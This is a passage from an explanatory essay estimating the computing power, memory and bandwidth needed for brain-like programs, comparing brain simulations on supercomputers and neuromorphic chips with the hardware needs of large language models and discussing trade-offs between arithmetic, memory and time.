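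CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses contain no more information than the seed, scan data and rules that generate them, whereas a person's synapses hold what that person has learned. A program that matched human performance by keeping such knowledge in its synapses would have to store them in some form, so the 21.8% figure does not lower the estimate of 1e14 to 1e15 bytes for a brain-like program.

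### Izhikevich's 50-day second

Eugene Izhikevich regenerated synapses for the same reason in 2005, with far less hardware. His model had 1e11 neurons and almost 1e15 synapses, ten times as many as CerebroSim's. According to his account, reproduced in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second, which is about 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

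The 10,000 terabytes of weights that Izhikevich could not store would have come to about 370 terabytes for each of the 27 processors. He could regenerate the weights because this model did not learn either. The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, where he worked, explained that the human-sized version had the same anatomy as a smaller model "but no plasticity" (reproduced in Gruber, 2013).

At 3 billion clock cycles per second, the 27 processors used about 3.5e17 cycles to simulate one second, or 350 per synapse. A cycle is not the same as a FLOP, and these cycles include waiting for memory and rebuilding synapses. Still, the total is only a few times the 1e17 FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The run was very slow, but it could finish with so little memory because the machine did not have to store every synapse.

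### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

A simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku suggests that a model with more detailed neurons than CerebroSim's, which are very simple, does not keep the arithmetic units busier. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute, the Seattle research organisation that helped to build it. Anton Arkhipov of the institute told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of connected compartments. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

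The mouse cortex simulation sustained 7.31e15 FLOP/s on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, about 92% of the 158,976 reported by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. That share of Fugaku's Linpack rate would be about 4.05e17 FLOP/s, so the simulation ran at 1.8% of the speed Linpack would have reached on those nodes, and at a smaller share of their peak. The equivalent figure for CerebroSim is 1.4%.

The two programs do very different amounts of arithmetic. The Fugaku run took 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity and performed about 26 billion FLOPs per neuron per simulated second, while Carlsmith allows at most a million. So a simulation can run at a low share of peak performance even when its neurons are detailed and it does a lot of arithmetic. Simulating a human brain's 1e11 neurons in real time, with the same detail and the same arithmetic per neuron, would take about 2.6e21 FLOP/s, more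 than Carlsmith thinks is likely to be necessary.

### The Digital Brain's 14,012 graphics processors

A group at Fudan University ran the whole-brain model described in *Digital Twin Brain* on 14,012 graphics processors. Together they have a theoretical peak of 1.26e17 FLOP/s, or about 9e12 per processor, and 224 terabytes of graphics memory. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, so this memory comes to 4.7 bytes per synapse, which must also cover everything else the model stores. Memory determined how many neurons each processor could hold.

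The group measured the rate of arithmetic separately for each stage of the calculation. With neurons firing about seven times a second, each processor achieved the following:

| Stage | FLOP/s per processor | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Updating neurons' voltages | 5.4e10 | 0.6% |
| Adding up spikes from the same processor | 2.2e9 | 0.02% |
| Adding up spikes from other processors | 2.9e9 | 0.03% |
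| Updating the synaptic variables | 7.3e10 | 0.8% |
| Calculating the resulting currents | 1.5e11 | 1.7% |

The lowest rates are in the two stages that handle spikes, where reads from memory are irregular. The other stages go through every neuron in order and run 20 to 70 times faster, but still stay below 2% of peak.

Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired an average of 7 times per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The time less than doubled while the firing rate rose more than fourfold. Extending a straight line through the first and last results to zero spikes gives about 49 seconds, so roughly three-quarters of the time at the lowest rate seems to go to work the program does every millisecond regardless of what the neurons are doing.

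The brain's wiring adds further delay. Some regions have many more connections than others, so some processors have more work, and the others must wait for the slowest before starting the next step. In one test the slowest processor took 1.6 times as long as the average. The group also built an artificial network in which each voxel connected only to two neighbours. It ran considerably faster than a realistic network with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. Careful placement of neurons recovered some of the lost speed. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, report that it cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to about half.

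Even so, Lu and colleagues had to simplify the model to fit the machine. Neurons in its cortex receive an average of 1,000 synapses each, whereas real ones can have as many as 10,000. The group attributes this restriction to limited bandwidth to memory and between processors. A model with realistic synapse counts would presumably have had more overhead than the published times indicate.

### Chips with memory beside the arithmetic units

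If simulations are slow mainly because processors wait for data from memory, one solution is to put memory next to the processor cores. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, using Graphcore chips, in which every core has its own small, fast memory. They simulated a standard benchmark model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses.

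Their program divides the cores into a grid. Each core stores only the synapses that run from one group of neurons to another, so when a spike arrives the core finds everything it needs in its own memory. Four chips ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time. The best results they list for each type of hardware are:

| Hardware | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine designed for simulating neurons | 1.0 times |
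| Two nodes with ordinary processors | 1.9 times |
| One RTX 4090 graphics processor | 3.7 times |
| 35 boards of reconfigurable chips with a dedicated spike router | 20 times |
| Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 times |

All of these run in real time or faster, so simulating neurons on a computer is not inherently slower than a brain. The benchmark is small enough to fit in memory close to the processors, but adding hardware soon stops helping. Going from four Graphcore chips to eight reduced the speed to at most 15.6 times real time. On four chips, each thread already had only about 2.7 active synapses to process per time step, so dividing the work further gained little and added communication.

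Capacity is a bigger obstacle. The benchmark's 300 million synapses need at least four Graphcore chips. At the same density, 1e14 synapses would take about 1.3 million chips. On-chip memory solves the bandwidth problem but worsens the storage shortage, at least with current designs.

Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate features of the brain. Many of them compute only when a spike arrives, so they don't update idle synapses. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The brain has 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, which they reduced to 15 million by merging those that join the same pair of neurons. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and the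 speed advantage grew as the neurons became less active.

The fly network was hard to fit onto the chips because a few of its neurons have around 10,000 connections, far more than the small memory beside each core could easily hold. The team had to compress the connections, cap the largest weights and use less precise arithmetic. The 12 chips held 15 million connections, so a network with 1e14 connections would need about 80 million chips at the same density. Other neuromorphic designs are more restrictive. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the analogue BrainScaleS-2 system would need over 2,000 chips for their square millimetre of cortex alone.

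A fixed design can also be slow at work it was not built for. SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of one millisecond, and an early run of the cortical benchmark with 0.1-millisecond steps was 20 times slower than real time. The benchmark ran in real time only after programmers redistributed the work to suit that model.

### Activity is not task performance

All these simulations reproduce patterns of spikes, and none of them does what a person can do. CerebroSim's developers compared a normal brain at rest with an epileptic one and found that firing was more clustered and irregular in the epileptic one. The fruit-fly team stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and checked that the right few hundred others responded. These are sensible tests of a simulator, but a simulation can pass them without being able to read, plan or write code.

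The Digital Brain comes closest to an exception, since its developers say it performed a visual task. One of the researchers looked at pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The team worked out which input currents would reproduce the activity recorded in the primary visual region of his brain, and fed them into the same region of the model. They then used a statistical formula, fitted to his real brain activity and ratings, to turn the model's activity into predicted ratings. These correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575. However, the model's input was derived from a brain that had already seen the pictures, not from the pictures themselves, and the ratings were calculated by the formula outside the model.

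Neither more computing power nor running at 80% of peak would fix this, because CerebroSim's synapses are random and nobody has measured the connections and weights that a human brain uses to perform such tasks.

The measured overhead therefore applies to a narrow class of programs. A network like CerebroSim's that does 1e15 FLOP/s of arithmetic would need hardware with a peak of about 9e16 FLOP/s. The overhead varies even within this class, since the Digital Brain's spike-handling stages would need a peak several thousand times their useful rate. A program that matched human performance by other means, using large blocks of numbers stored in order and reused many times, might avoid most of these delays. Linpack, run on the same LineShine nodes, needs a peak 1.25 times its useful rate.

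## Working out the machine needed to run a language model

Nobody has a program that does what a brain does, so any calculation about a brain-like machine has to assume one. Language models already exist and perform many human tasks, and some developers publish enough detail to calculate the arithmetic, storage and bandwidth their models need.

### Three formulas

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which multiply it by the model's parameters, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Patel and Singh divide this work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and uses each parameter it fetches for many tokens, so arithmetic limits its speed. During decode, it writes the answer token by token, and with only one user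 it uses each parameter it fetches for only one token.

Three formulas give the approximate requirements of decode:

- FLOPs per token = 2 × active parameters
- bytes held = total parameters × bytes per parameter
- bytes read per token = active parameters × bytes per parameter

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which may be far fewer than its total. Each is used in one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of 2.

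Suppose a model has 1e12 parameters, uses 3e10 of them for each token, stores each in one byte and writes 50 tokens per second. It needs:

- arithmetic: 2 × 3e10 × 50 = 3e12 FLOP/s
- storage: 1e12 × 1 = 1e12 bytes
- bandwidth: 3e10 × 1 × 50 = 1.5e12 bytes per second

A V100 has more than 30 times the necessary FLOP/s, but it can hold only 3% of the model and reads its memory at about 60% of the required rate. A B200 has 750 times the necessary FLOP/s and five times the necessary bandwidth, but it holds less than a fifth of the model. Storing the model therefore takes six B200s, and serving one user at this speed would use about 0.02% of their combined peak FLOP/s.

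Those six chips could generate text faster, since together they read 4.8e13 bytes per second, enough for 1,600 tokens per second. At that rate they would still reach only 0.7% of peak, because the model performs two FLOPs per byte and a B200 needs about 281 FLOPs per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. CerebroSim reached a similar 1.1% of peak on LineShine, and waiting for memory was a large part of the reason there too.

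### Mixture-of-experts models

The illustrative model is close to a real one, Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Kimi K2 has 1e12 parameters and uses 3.2e10 of them per token, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*.

Such models are mixtures of experts, so they hold many more parameters than they use for each token. An expert is a block of parameters within a layer, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. In Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, all but one of the 93 layers have 896 experts each. The router picks 16 of them, and two more experts in each layer run for every token. Running every parameter for every token would take 27 times as much arithmetic. The design also reduces how much the machine reads from memory, but as Patel and Singh point out, all the experts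 have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October 2026. Its documentation gives 1.05e12 total and 4.9e10 active parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives a slightly higher active count, 5.2e10, and reports that the 4-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes and that Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 processors to run it. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the file would be 525 gigabytes. The difference is probably scaling factors and parts of the model stored at higher precision.

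Four B200s hold 768 gigabytes, so the storage formula predicts the official requirement well. A buyer who considered only FLOP/s would have concluded that one chip was several hundred times more than enough. Mistral used far more processors, 3,800, to train the model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, has about 2.8e12 total and 1.04e11 active parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3 has the same counts, so it is the best guide to the size of each parameter. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 4-bit weights, but the configuration reproduced in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* does not apply that format to the attention layers or the shared experts. The dimensions listed there imply that only about 4.9e10 of the active parameters belong to the experts that the router chooses. The other 5.5e10 run for every token,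 mostly at higher precision. If these take two bytes each, the model reads about 1.4e11 bytes per token. The true figure is probably more than twice the 5.2e10 bytes it would read if every active parameter took 4 bits.

The table assumes that K3.1 Pro uses the same number formats as K3, and that each model writes 50 tokens per second for one user.

| | Illustrative model | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
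|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, FLOP/s | 3e12 | 4.9e12 | 1.0e13 |
| Storage, bytes | 1e12 | 6.1e11 | 1.6e12 |
| Reading, bytes per second | 1.5e12 | at least 1.2e12 | 6.8e12 |
| Share of one B200's peak FLOP/s | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of one B200's bandwidth | 19% | at least 15% | 85% |
| B200s needed for storage | 6 | 4 | 9 |

With one user, K3.1 Pro needs about 0.15 bytes of memory per FLOP/s, and the illustrative model needs 0.33. A program that stores every synapse needs 0.1 to 1 byte per FLOP/s. A large language model serving a single user is therefore about as badly matched to current chips as a brain-like program would be.

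### The key-value cache

The parameters are not the only thing in memory. In an attention layer, each new token draws on information from the tokens before it, in the form of two lists of numbers per token, called a key and a value. The model stores these in a key-value cache so that it does not have to calculate them again at every step. Patel and Singh give its size for one conversation with 16-bit numbers:

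- bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last 2 is for the bytes each number occupies. Heads are units that run side by side within an attention layer. For GPT-3, the formula gives 4.7 million bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, much longer than GPT-3 could accept, would need 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 for the weights.

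Newer designs shrink the cache. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a summary whose size doesn't grow with the text, and the other 24 store one compressed list of 512 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 25,000 bytes per token, or 26 gigabytes for the longest text the model accepts, about a million tokens. If all 93 layers stored full keys and values, the same text would take 4.8 terabytes, three times as much as the model.

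K3.1 Pro reads less of this cache than K3 does. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that a learned indexer in those 24 layers selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, where K3 used all of them. At a million tokens, the layers read about a five-hundredth as much, not counting what the indexer reads to make its selection. The model still needs as much storage, because it may select any earlier token at the next step.

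Caches also save arithmetic between requests. A model working on a long programming task receives the same growing history with each request. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), over 90% of the input in coding work comes from a stored cache, and the company charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

### Serving many users at once

Companies avoid most of the waste by batching. They generate the next token for many users together, so one fetch of a parameter serves them all.

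In the illustrative model each use of a parameter contributes two FLOPs per byte, so a B200 needs about 141 tokens per parameter to reach its peak. Only about one token in 33 uses any given expert's parameters, so the batch has to be 33 times larger, about 4,700 users. The requirements then come into balance:

- arithmetic: 4,700 × 3e12 = 1.4e16 FLOP/s, or 6.3 B200s
- reading every parameter 50 times per second: 5e13 bytes per second, or 6.3 B200s
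- storing the parameters: 1e12 bytes, or 5.2 B200s

Seven chips would serve 4,700 people, whereas serving one person took six. This is the balanced machine that the idealising assumption describes, but it leaves out the reading of caches. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data to be read per user. If each cache takes a gigabyte, roughly what K3 stores for 40,000 tokens, and the model reads all of it for each token, the machine needs 36 chips to provide enough bandwidth, instead of 6.3. The arithmetic units would then run at about 17% of peak.

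Batching works only because every user shares the same parameters. If each of the 4,700 copies instead learned from its own experience by changing its parameters, as a person's synapses change, a parameter fetched for one copy would be wrong for all the others. The arithmetic would still need 6.3 B200s, but reading the parameters would need about 880 and storing them about 24,500.

A brain-like program that learned by changing its synapses would also have this problem, with 1e14 bytes or more per copy. Today's language models mostly avoid it because they store what they pick up during a conversation in the cache, not in the parameters. A learning system could avoid part of it by sharing one set of parameters and storing only a small set of changes for each copy, but it's an open question whether small changes are enough for human-like learning.

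### Chips with the model in on-chip memory

NVIDIA's processors and Google's TPUs keep the model in stacked memory beside the processor, while chips from Groq, Cerebras and Graphcore keep it in on-chip memory. One Cerebras WSE-3 wafer has 14,000 times the bandwidth that the illustrative model needs for one user.

The drawback is again limited capacity. The illustrative model would occupy 23 wafers and K3.1 Pro about 36, not counting caches. Groq's first chip held only about 230 megabytes, so the illustrative model would need over 4,000 of them.

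On-chip memory also saves energy. Patel and Singh put the energy for one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating point operation. At those rates, fetching the illustrative model's parameters for one user would take roughly 240 to 490 watts, while the arithmetic would take about 10 watts. These figures are for an older generation of chips, and modern stacked memory uses less energy, but reading from it still takes much more than the arithmetic.

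Which design is better depends on what the buyer wants. Six B200s can hold the illustrative model and spread their cost over many users, but their memory bandwidth limits how fast they can answer each one. The on-chip designs need much more silicon to hold the same model but can answer a single user much faster. That speed matters more now that models often reason at length before they answer.

### Utilisation in training and use

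By March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published enough about its V3 model to calculate utilisation for both training and generation. V3 uses 3.7e10 parameters per token. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. DeepSeek reported that training used about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That comes to 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak, close to the one-third that Cotra assumed for future hardware.

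In everyday service, a node of eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens per second. At two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, each chip sustained 1.4e14 FLOP/s, or 14% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of this arithmetic, and the chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, the percentages for generation and training would both be half as large. With either peak, generation had less than half the utilization of training, even with heavy batching.

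Some of the shortfall comes from communication, because the experts are on different chips and each token has to travel to the ones it needs. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of connecting the chips and dividing Kimi K3 among them. On average, communication took 89% of the time. The fastest arrangement finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.6. The average includes poor arrangements that no operator would choose, so it is not an estimate of real practice, but the sixteen-fold range shows how little the chips' FLOP/s alone determine the speed.

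Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the server maker IEIT Systems describe a test on real hardware in *Co-Fabric*. They replaced an Ethernet-based network between 64 AI chips with one of their own design, and DeepSeek's R1 model ran 30 to 80% faster. Since a better network can only save time spent on communication, communication must have taken at least 23 to 44% of the running time with the old network.

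Throughput varies even between runs of the same program on the same machine. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5's throughput on eight B200s differed by up to 22% between repeated tests, mostly because it rose as the server warmed up.

With a utilisation figure, we can estimate how many chips K3.1 Pro would need for a realistic service. Serving a thousand users at 50 tokens per second each takes 1.0e16 FLOP/s. At DeepSeek's 14% utilisation, that requires a peak of 7.4e16 FLOP/s, or 33 B200s. The parameters and a gigabyte of cache per user would fit on 14 B200s, so about 33 should be enough if K3.1 Pro achieves a similar utilisation on newer hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3, because the model runs more efficiently across a larger group of closely linked chips. The estimate of 33 is within a factor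 of two of 64, whereas dividing the required FLOP/s by each chip's peak, without allowing for utilisation, gives five chips.

### Carlsmith's three tasks

Besides the one-hour software problem and the one-week *Nature* review, Carlsmith gave a third example: a computer matching the brain should be able to earn a perfect score within six hours on new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. In 2020 no AI system could do any of the three.

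K3.1 Pro completed 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's own tests, according to Metro Libre. In each task, a model must finish a piece of work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot also says K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, writing more than 3,000 lines of code, and estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks.

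Neither result exactly matches Carlsmith's task, because the benchmark score does not show how many tasks the model finished within an hour, and he did not say how complex the problem should be. But the models can clearly solve many problems that would fit his description. The hardware needed for K3.1 Pro is also known, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters. Writing for an hour at 50 tokens per second takes 3.7e16 FLOPs, about 1% of what a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s would do in that time. Nobody can do this calculation for Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic has not published its size.

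The start-up Axiom Math entered its system AxiomProver in the December 2025 Putnam competition. According to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor supplied the problems as each session began. The system solved 8 of the 12 problems within the exam time and the other four over the following days, too late for Carlsmith's deadline. It wrote every proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to a thread title in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, another system, Seed Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 in nine hours. Models have improved greatly at mathematics since then, so the time limit may no longer be an obstacle.

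Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the tokens spent on each problem, from 249,000 to 21 million, for a total of about 105 million. Axiom has not stated what hardware it used. Generating these tokens with a model that has as many active parameters as K3.1 Pro would take 2.2e19 FLOPs, or 1e15 FLOP/s over six hours, which happens to be Carlsmith's central figure. With 3e10 active parameters, it would take 2.9e14 FLOP/s. Neither figure is an estimate of Axiom's real machine, since the size of its model is unknown and the proof checker also needs computing power. The speed of one conversation is the wrong measure for a task like this, because producing 105 million tokens in six hours requires about 4,900 tokens per second, the output of nearly 100 copies running at 50 tokens per second each.

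**The *Nature* review.** There is much less evidence on this task. Moonshot's model card reports more than 40 benchmarks for K3, but none involves reviewing a scientific paper. A fair test would need randomly chosen submissions and editors who compared the reviews without knowing who or what wrote them. Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the deadline is a week and K3.1 Pro could process a paper and its review, perhaps 50,000 tokens, with about 1e16 FLOPs.

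### What a working system proves

When a system performs a task on a known machine, that machine is enough for the task. This holds without any assumptions about memory, bandwidth or overhead, because the machine had to supply all of them. It also shows that the program can be written. Even an accurate estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't show that a machine with that much power would be enough, or that anyone could write the program.

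The proof covers only the tasks in the test, though. Carlsmith's definition of enough computing power requires some program for every cognitive task a human brain can do, and a model that solves two-thirds of a set of terminal tasks is far from satisfying it. Successes by different systems can't be added up either, because AxiomProver's proofs and K3.1 Pro's code do not show that one machine could hold a single program that matches both systems.

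A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence about the machine the task needs than a success is, because the program may be at fault. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same number of total and active parameters, so they need nearly the same machine. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, K3 scored 56% using software tools in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro scored 70% a few months later. Some of the gain may come from spending more tokens on each question, but many of the questions K3 missed did not need a bigger machine.

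## How FLOP/s can be traded for memory, communication and time

A program can often do less arithmetic if it has more memory, faster links or more time, and it can manage with less of these if it does more arithmetic. The smallest number of FLOP/s that would match a person therefore depends on the computer's memory, the speed of its links and the time allowed, as well as on the task.

### A table of every answer

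Carlsmith's extreme case is a giant look-up table that holds every answer in advance. Suppose a system receives 1,000 tokens of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. A table with an answer for each would need almost no arithmetic, because the input, read as a number of about 15,610 bits, is the address of its answer. But the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Filling in the table would also require a program that could already do the task, run once for each of the 10^4,699 inputs.

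Smaller lookup tables are realistic. A petabyte of memory (1e15 bytes) can hold an eight-byte answer for every possible three-token input, though four-token inputs would need 50,000 times as much. A practical program could look up common short phrases and calculate the rest, and more memory would let it look up more.

F(M, B, T) is the fewest FLOP/s with which any program can perform the task, given M bytes of memory, B bytes per second of bandwidth and a deadline T. F never rises when M, B or T increases, because a program can leave the extra unused. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate but not unrealistically abundant, and gives no figure for either.

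Many amounts of memory fit that description. A machine with 1e15 FLOP/s and the same ratio of memory to FLOP/s as a V100 would have 3e11 bytes. A machine with one byte per synapse would have 1e14 to 1e15 bytes, roughly 300 to 3,000 times as much. Engineers could build either one, so the restriction excludes the giant table but does not determine how much memory to assume.

This matters less for Carlsmith's conclusion than for claims about the minimum FLOP/s needed. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough with some amount of memory, it is still enough with more. But someone whose computer has less than that unstated amount can't tell how many extra FLOP/s would make up for the shortage, or whether any number would.

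### Storing results to save arithmetic

The cryptographer Martin Hellman worked out a compromise between storing everything and calculating everything in 1980. Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and an attacker has the encrypted form of a known message and wants the key. Trying every key takes up to N encryptions and almost no memory. A table of the message encrypted under every key takes N entries and a single look-up. Hellman's method is in between:

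1. Choose a key, encrypt the known message with it, turn the result into another key by a fixed rule, and repeat many times to form a chain.
2. Store only the first and last key of each chain, and build enough chains to cover most of the keys.
3. To find an unknown key, apply the same steps to the encrypted message until the result matches the end of a stored chain.
4. Go back to the start of that chain and recalculate it until the key appears.

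Leaving out small factors, T × M² = N², where T is the number of steps for each search, M is the number of stored chains and N is the number of possible keys. With 1e12 possible keys, storing 1e8 chains reduces each search from 1e12 steps to 1e8. Storing ten times as many chains would reduce each search another hundredfold, to 1e6 steps.

Building the chains takes about N encryptions, as many as one exhaustive search, so the method only saves computation for an attacker who will use the chains repeatedly. Training a neural network is similar, since it is a huge calculation whose stored results reduce the computation needed for each later answer.

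Some language models now use look-up tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory for common phrases that researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University added to mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary language model can't look up a phrase, so it must work out the meaning each time. In one example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only Wales in its first few layers and doesn't represent Diana until about the sixth.

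Engram uses a hash function, a quick calculation, to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a large table. It fetches the lists of numbers in those rows and adds them to the model's own calculation. A small component called a gate adjusts how much these numbers count, because a phrase can have several meanings and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row.

The model reads the same number of rows per token however large the table is, so a bigger table needs no extra arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues enlarged a model's table to about 13 billion parameters while keeping its active parameters at 568 million. Its predictions kept improving, but each equal gain required multiplying the table's size by roughly the same factor.

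Another comparison used two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, both using 3.8 billion per token. One had 72 experts per layer for the router to choose from, while the other had 55 plus a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The model with the table took 46,000 training steps to reach the prediction error the other reached in 50,000, saving 8% of the training arithmetic. After 50,000 steps, it scored 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 50.9% for the model without a table.

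A table can replace only some of the computation. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they moved 20 to 25% of the spare parameters (those a token does not use) from experts to the table. When they moved about 60%, the advantage disappeared, and moving more made the model worse than one with no table. Looking up a phrase doesn't help with reasoning that depends on the wider context. When the researchers switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept 29 to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. Switching off the table may exaggerate the difference, since the model had never learned to work without it.

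The extra memory can be slow because the row numbers depend only on the text, which lets the computer request the rows while it is still calculating earlier layers. In a test on an NVIDIA H800, Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in the host computer's memory, and a model with 8 billion parameters lost only 2.8% of its speed.

### Repeating arithmetic to save storage

Training a neural network takes more memory than running it, partly because the computer has to keep each layer's outputs, called activations, until it works backwards through the layers to adjust the weights. Activation checkpointing saves memory by keeping only some activations and recalculating the rest when they are needed. In a network of 100 equal layers, the computer could keep every tenth layer's output. On the way back, it would recalculate ten layers at a time from the nearest earlier stored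 output, so it would hold about 20 sets of activations instead of 100.

Recomputing activations during training instead of storing them adds about one forward pass, which raises the computation from six FLOPs per parameter per token to eight. A computer without enough memory to store the activations therefore needs about a third more arithmetic to train the same network. Brain simulators that regenerate synapses instead of storing them also use more computation to save memory, as would a language model that ran without a key-value cache.

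In theory, the trade can go much further. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that a calculation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several long tapes, needs memory proportional to at most √(t log t). The best earlier result, from the 1970s, was t ÷ log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the earlier result gives about 25 billion cells of tape and the new one about 6 million.

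The proof divides the calculation into blocks of steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the whole calculation forms a tree with the final answer at its root. Keeping separate results for every level of the tree would save no memory, so Williams uses an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It adds each new result to memory that already holds something else and subtracts it later, which lets all the levels share most of the same memory. But the machine has to recalculate the same blocks many times.

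The theorem does not guarantee a practical running time. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) points out that the Cook–Mertz algorithm's running time is not polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size. In *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026) put the running time of the full simulation at 2 to a power proportional to √(t log t). To simulate a trillion steps, again ignoring constant factors, the number of steps needed would have about 1.9 million digits. Their own method is faster, but the number would still have about 300,000 digits, and the method needs a large second memory whose contents it must restore afterwards. Williams leaves open whether a moderate saving in memory could require only a moderate amount of extra time.

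The theorem also counts only working memory, not the input, which the machine can reread any number of times. A trained network's weights would be part of that input, so the theorem gives no way to shrink the 1e14 bytes or more that a brain-like program might have to store.

The theorem is also harder to apply to ordinary computers, because they can jump to any address in memory, while a Turing machine has to move along its tapes. Williams can extend it to ordinary computers only when the order of their memory accesses is easy to calculate in advance. Otherwise, a Turing machine may need about t² steps to do what an ordinary computer does in t. The theorem's memory requirement is roughly the square root of the number of steps, so with that many steps it is about t and the saving disappears. *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives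 strong evidence that this nearly quadratic slowdown is unavoidable. Henzinger and colleagues report that a recent OpenAI manuscript achieves a smaller saving for ordinary computers, with memory of roughly t^(4/5), or about 4 billion cells for a trillion steps.

The theorem also limits how much time extra memory can save. It implies that some problems solvable with s cells of memory take nearly s² steps on a multitape machine, however much tape the machine uses.

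### Smaller models that reason for longer

A language model with few parameters can partly make up for its small size by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Every extra token takes another pass through the model, so this saves memory but requires more arithmetic and time.

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained several much smaller models on R1's written reasoning. One of them, with 7.6 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters but did not use long reasoning, solved 39.2%.

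The small model takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the small model needs about a fifth as many FLOPs per token. If the small model generates more than five times as many tokens as V3, which is common for reasoning models, it uses more FLOPs in total in exchange for needing a forty-fourth of the memory.

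On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, V3 scored higher than the small model, with 59.1% against 49.1%. These questions depend more on knowledge, and reasoning for longer can't recover a fact that the model never stored. The Engram tests suggest a similar division, since factual answers depended heavily on the table and reading comprehension did not.

The length of reasoning also varies between problems, so the amount of arithmetic needed varies widely even for one system taking one exam. In the Putnam competition of December 2025, AxiomProver used 84 times as many tokens on one problem as on another.

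### Communication and the production function

Paul Christiano, whose bandwidth figures put the brain below a single V100, also suggested a more general way to relate communication to computation. Carlsmith describes it as using a production function, which economists use to relate output to inputs such as labour and machinery. Here the inputs would be computation and communication, and the output would be performance.

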